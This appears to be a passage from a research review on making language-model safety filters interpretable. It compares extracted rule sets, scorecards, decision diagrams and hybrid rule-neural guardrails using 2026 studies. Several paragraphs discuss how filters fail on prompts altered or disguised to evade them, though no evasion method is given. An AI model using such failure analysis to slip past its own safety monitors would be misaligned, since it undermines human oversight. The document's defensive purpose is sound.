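Accuracy and fidelity scores describe performance on a particular set of inputs, but people trying to get past a filter choose inputs from outside that set. A rule set that agrees with a classifier on 99.9% of ordinary conversations could still disagree with it on every input chosen to evade the filter.

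Most extracted rules have this problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that most surrogate models only have to agree with their target on a finite set of examples.

GloVE's results show how quickly agreement between a filter and its extracted rules can drop. Gajcin and colleagues altered 100 prompts from a moderation data set in a way that should not have affected their classification. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. They present this as a sign that the rules are robust, but it also means that the rules no longer describe the filter. The two had almost the same accuracy on the original data, so they must disagree on about a third of the altered prompts. Fidelity can then be at most about 68%, compared with 83% on the original data.

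Neural filters have no better guarantee than rule sets. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) used formal verification to check whether three toxicity classifiers treat every point in certain regions of harmful content as harmful. All three failed in every configuration, so their good test scores had not ruled out errors within these regions. The result doesn't measure how often the classifiers fail in practice, because such a region can contain points that correspond to no real text.

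Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on conversations that had been disguised in three ways. It still caught at least 71% of them in every category, while GPT-4, which judged only the text, missed most or all of them in some categories. This is evidence for monitoring activations. But the researchers did not search for weaknesses in GAVEL's own detectors, which they leave to future work. *Language Model Security Modules* takes the same position and treats resistance to such a search as a property of each detector, which the rules above it cannot supply.

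### Counts and scorecards

Letting rules count how many conditions hold prevents the worst growth in rule-set size, and LLMSymGuard's results suggest that a filter sometimes needs counts for accuracy as well. Counts help most when many weak signs agree and none is decisive.

However, even a short count can be unreadable. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a filter that counts how many of a model's internal values have the expected sign, positive or negative. It separates harmful from harmless prompts well. On all eight models tested, a random harmful prompt gets a higher count than a random harmless one between 93% and 99% of the time. But the individual values have no names, so an operator who knows that enough signs agree still learns nothing about the prompt.

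With a scorecard, an operator can write a soft exception, for example by subtracting points if a text warns about scams. Strong evidence of harm can then outweigh the exception, which a strict NOT doesn't allow. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) gives an idea of what weights can add. In a language model designed to have more interpretable internal values, seven values chosen from a single hazardous request detected 41 of 100 hazardous requests, with 11 false alarms among 100 harmless ones. A weighted sum of 15 values, fitted to many requests, detected 99, with eight false alarms.

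Apart from the difference in weights, the better of those two detectors also used more values and more training examples. All 200 test requests came from five templates, and the paper calls the test a proof of concept. The better detector's weighted sum also uses the values as numbers. A scorecard that first reduces each value to yes or no could lose much of this accuracy, as happened with the financial scorecards of Lumadjeng and colleagues.

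Scorecards are a reasonable choice if the operator is willing to explain decisions as totals, but not if a policy always forbids a particular combination, because a large enough negative score elsewhere could cancel that combination's score.

### Decision diagrams for checking

A diagram with 30,480 nodes is too large for a person to read, but a computer can use it to answer questions about the filter. GAVEL's feature set is small enough for a plain truth table. The 23 concepts have 8,388,608 combinations, and the nine rules flag 7,693,736 (92%) of them, though few real conversations contain nearly as many concepts as a typical combination. Deleting the elections rule would change the decision for 27,864 combinations. Before deleting it, an operator could review a sample of these or check that they all contain electoral politics.

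This kind of check is exact, which is rare in AI safety. For instance, it can prove that a new exception never disables the rule on hate speech. But the proof takes the detectors' outputs as given, so it cannot show that the filter will recognise hate speech. Extending the proof to the detectors would mean verifying a neural network whose inputs are the activations of a much larger one.

### Adding a neural classifier

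The most practical remedy is probably to combine rules with a neural classifier, for example by blocking a prompt if either flags it. Llama Guard 3 blocked no harmless prompts in the LLMSymGuard test, so adding it to the best counting rule this way would leave the rule's false-alarm rate at 21.6%. If their errors were independent, the share of harmful prompts blocked would rise from 78.8% to about 87%. Blocking only prompts that both flag would eliminate false alarms in this test but, under the same assumption, would block only about 31% of harmful prompts.

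*GLiGuard* (2026) tested a simple version of the first arrangement, using several outputs of one neural network. The filter flags a prompt as unsafe if the network's general safety output labels it unsafe or another output assigns it to a category of harm. This raised the average F1 score over five benchmarks from 87.0 to 87.7. F1 rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, so the other three benchmarks must have lost about four points in total. The paper attributes these losses to more false alarms on borderline prompts. Combining outputs with OR can only add flags, so it helps most on benchmarks where nearly all the prompts are harmful.

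In another arrangement, used by *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the neural network recognizes risks and rules only decide what to do about them. The network outputs risk categories with confidence scores, and an operator can adjust the policy without retraining. This design is close to GAVEL's but uses broad risks instead of small concepts, so the rules are even simpler and an even larger part of each decision happens inside the network.

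If the classifier decides only the cases that no rule covers, the filter should record which part made each decision. An operator could then report, for example, that readable rules account for 80% of flags and the classifier for the rest. Without this figure, people may believe the whole filter is readable because its rules are.

### Turning an existing filter into rules

A more ambitious approach would extract a complete rule set from a safety classifier already in use and run the rules in its place. No 2026 paper seems to have done this. J-Miner comes closest, but Gao and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained for research, and running its rules without the original classifier still requires a second neural model. GloVE, from 2025, extracts rules from real safety filters, but those rules did little to help people predict a filter's decisions.

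*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) takes a different approach to making filters more efficient and easier to explain. It trains a filter to compress a teacher model's written reasoning into internal representations. The filter compares a safe and an unsafe reading of a prompt internally, and writes an explanation only on request. It runs about 19 times faster than its teacher and is more accurate in most tests. An operator gets an explanation in ordinary language, but no rule to edit and nothing a computer could check against every combination of features.
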